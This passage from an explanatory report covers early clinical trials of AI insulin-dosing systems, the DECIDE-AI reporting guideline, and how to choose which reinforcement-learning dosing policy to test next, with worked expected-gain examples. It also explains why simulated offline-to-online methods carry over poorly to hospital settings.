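Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the result mostly reflects the system's own doses. No patient in either group had severe low glucose. For the 75 patients in the iNCDSS group, this puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 4%.

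This trial tested a different system from RL-DITR, although both systems come from the same hospital group and their trials overlapped in time. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomized trials, warns that the label "AI-assisted" covers very different methods. Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of RL-DITR.

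*Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof-of-concept trial in another group of patients, people with type 1 diabetes. They need more insulin for high-fat meals and less when they exercise after eating. The right adjustment differs from person to person, so the system tries to learn it for each one. A 2026 review, *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, still describes such systems as emerging research tools rather than an established part of routine care.

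### What early trials should report

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI systems that advise on decisions. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts helped develop the guideline, which focuses on whether the system is useful in practice, whether it is safe, how people use it, and what a larger trial would need.

The checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* says that researchers should identify the study as an early clinical evaluation and state which patients and users the system is for, how it will fit into patients' care, and what current practice is. The summary should give the type of algorithm, the numbers of patients and users, the main safety measures, and the findings on human factors, meaning how people work with the system.

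DECIDE-AI covers the stage before large trials. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* compares it with SPIRIT-AI, which covers trial plans, and CONSORT-AI, which covers trial results, including an analysis of the system's errors. The review recommends documenting from the start how clinicians check, override or act on the system's recommendations.

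A supervised trial of a dosing policy should publish the recommendations doctors rejected as well as the adoption rate. Suppose doctors reject 10% of recommendations. If these were all sensible doses that the doctors found unfamiliar, the policy may be safer than its adoption rate suggests. If half of the rejected doses were dangerous, the policy is unfit to act without a doctor, even if no patient in the trial came to harm.

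### Choosing which policy to try next

Researchers often have several candidate policies but only enough patients to try a few. They can first estimate each policy's value from records or simulations, then try the policy with the largest expected gain, update its estimate and choose again.

Suppose that under current practice, patients spend 75% of the time in the target glucose range. If a candidate's estimated value is $\mu$, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of $\sigma$, its expected gain is

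$$G=(\mu-75)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-75}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $z$. This is the average improvement if testing revealed the policy's true value and the hospital kept the policy only if it beat current practice.

| Policy | Estimated time in range | Uncertainty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
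| A | 78% | 3 points | 3.2 points |
| B | 76% | 8 points | 3.7 points |
| C | 70% | 3 points | 0.1 points |

Policy B comes first, although A has the higher estimate, because B is more likely to turn out much better than expected. Suppose ten patients then try B and average 70%, with a standard error of 5 points. Weighting the old estimate and the new result by their precision gives

$$\frac{76/8^2+70/5^2}{1/8^2+1/5^2}\approx71.7$$

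The uncertainty falls to 4.2 points and B's expected gain to 0.5, so A is next.

This rule favours uncertain policies, which can endanger patients. Before the test, B had about an 8% chance of being more than 10 points worse than current practice, while A had almost no chance of this. A hospital could exclude any policy with more than a 5% chance and would then start with A, but this exclusion relies on the original estimates being accurate.

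In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), the researchers distrust such estimates enough not to use them. Their method starts every candidate with the value of a policy that acts at random. It then gives each one a turn in the live environment, where the policy both learns and takes a test. After each turn, the method fits a straight line to the policy's last few scores and forecasts its future score $\tilde v_i$, with an uncertainty of $\tilde s_i$. If $v^*$ is the best score so far, the next policy to run is the one with the smallest

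$$\frac{v^*-\tilde v_i}{\tilde s_i}$$

For example, if the best score is 80, a policy with a forecast of 76 and an uncertainty of 2 gets a value of 2. Another with a forecast of 70 and an uncertainty of 10 gets a value of 1, so it runs next because its value is lower. The method can therefore leave a policy that has stopped improving and return to it later.

The tests used simulated robots and mazes, with 23 recorded datasets and 16 candidate policies for each. Scores were scaled so that 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the best result any candidate could have reached with the whole budget.

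| Method | 750,000 live steps | 1 million live steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, no live training | 28.9 | 28.6 |
| Train one candidate chosen at random | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Divide the steps equally among all 16 | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| Choose the next candidate after each turn | 76.6 | 82.3 |

Choosing after each turn did best on average, but with the smaller budget, training a single candidate did better in several of the walking tasks, where policies needed a long time to start improving. In the mazes, the candidates scored worse on average than a random policy before live training, so putting a policy trained only on records straight into use calls for caution.

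The tests had no limit on dangerous actions. A simulated robot that falls over loses reward, but nobody gets hurt, so the method can try policies that might fail badly. The policies also change after every turn, which would be a problem in a hospital because evidence that one version is safe may not apply to the next.

A hospital also could not provide nearly that many live steps. Ying and colleagues' trial produced about ten recommendations per patient, so a million steps would take nearly 100,000 patients. Even the 1,000 steps that Bozkurt and colleagues used for each test would take about 100 patients. Patients also vary much more than repeated runs of one simulated robot. If patients varied as much as in the iNCDSS trial, researchers would need about 470 per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points in time in range.
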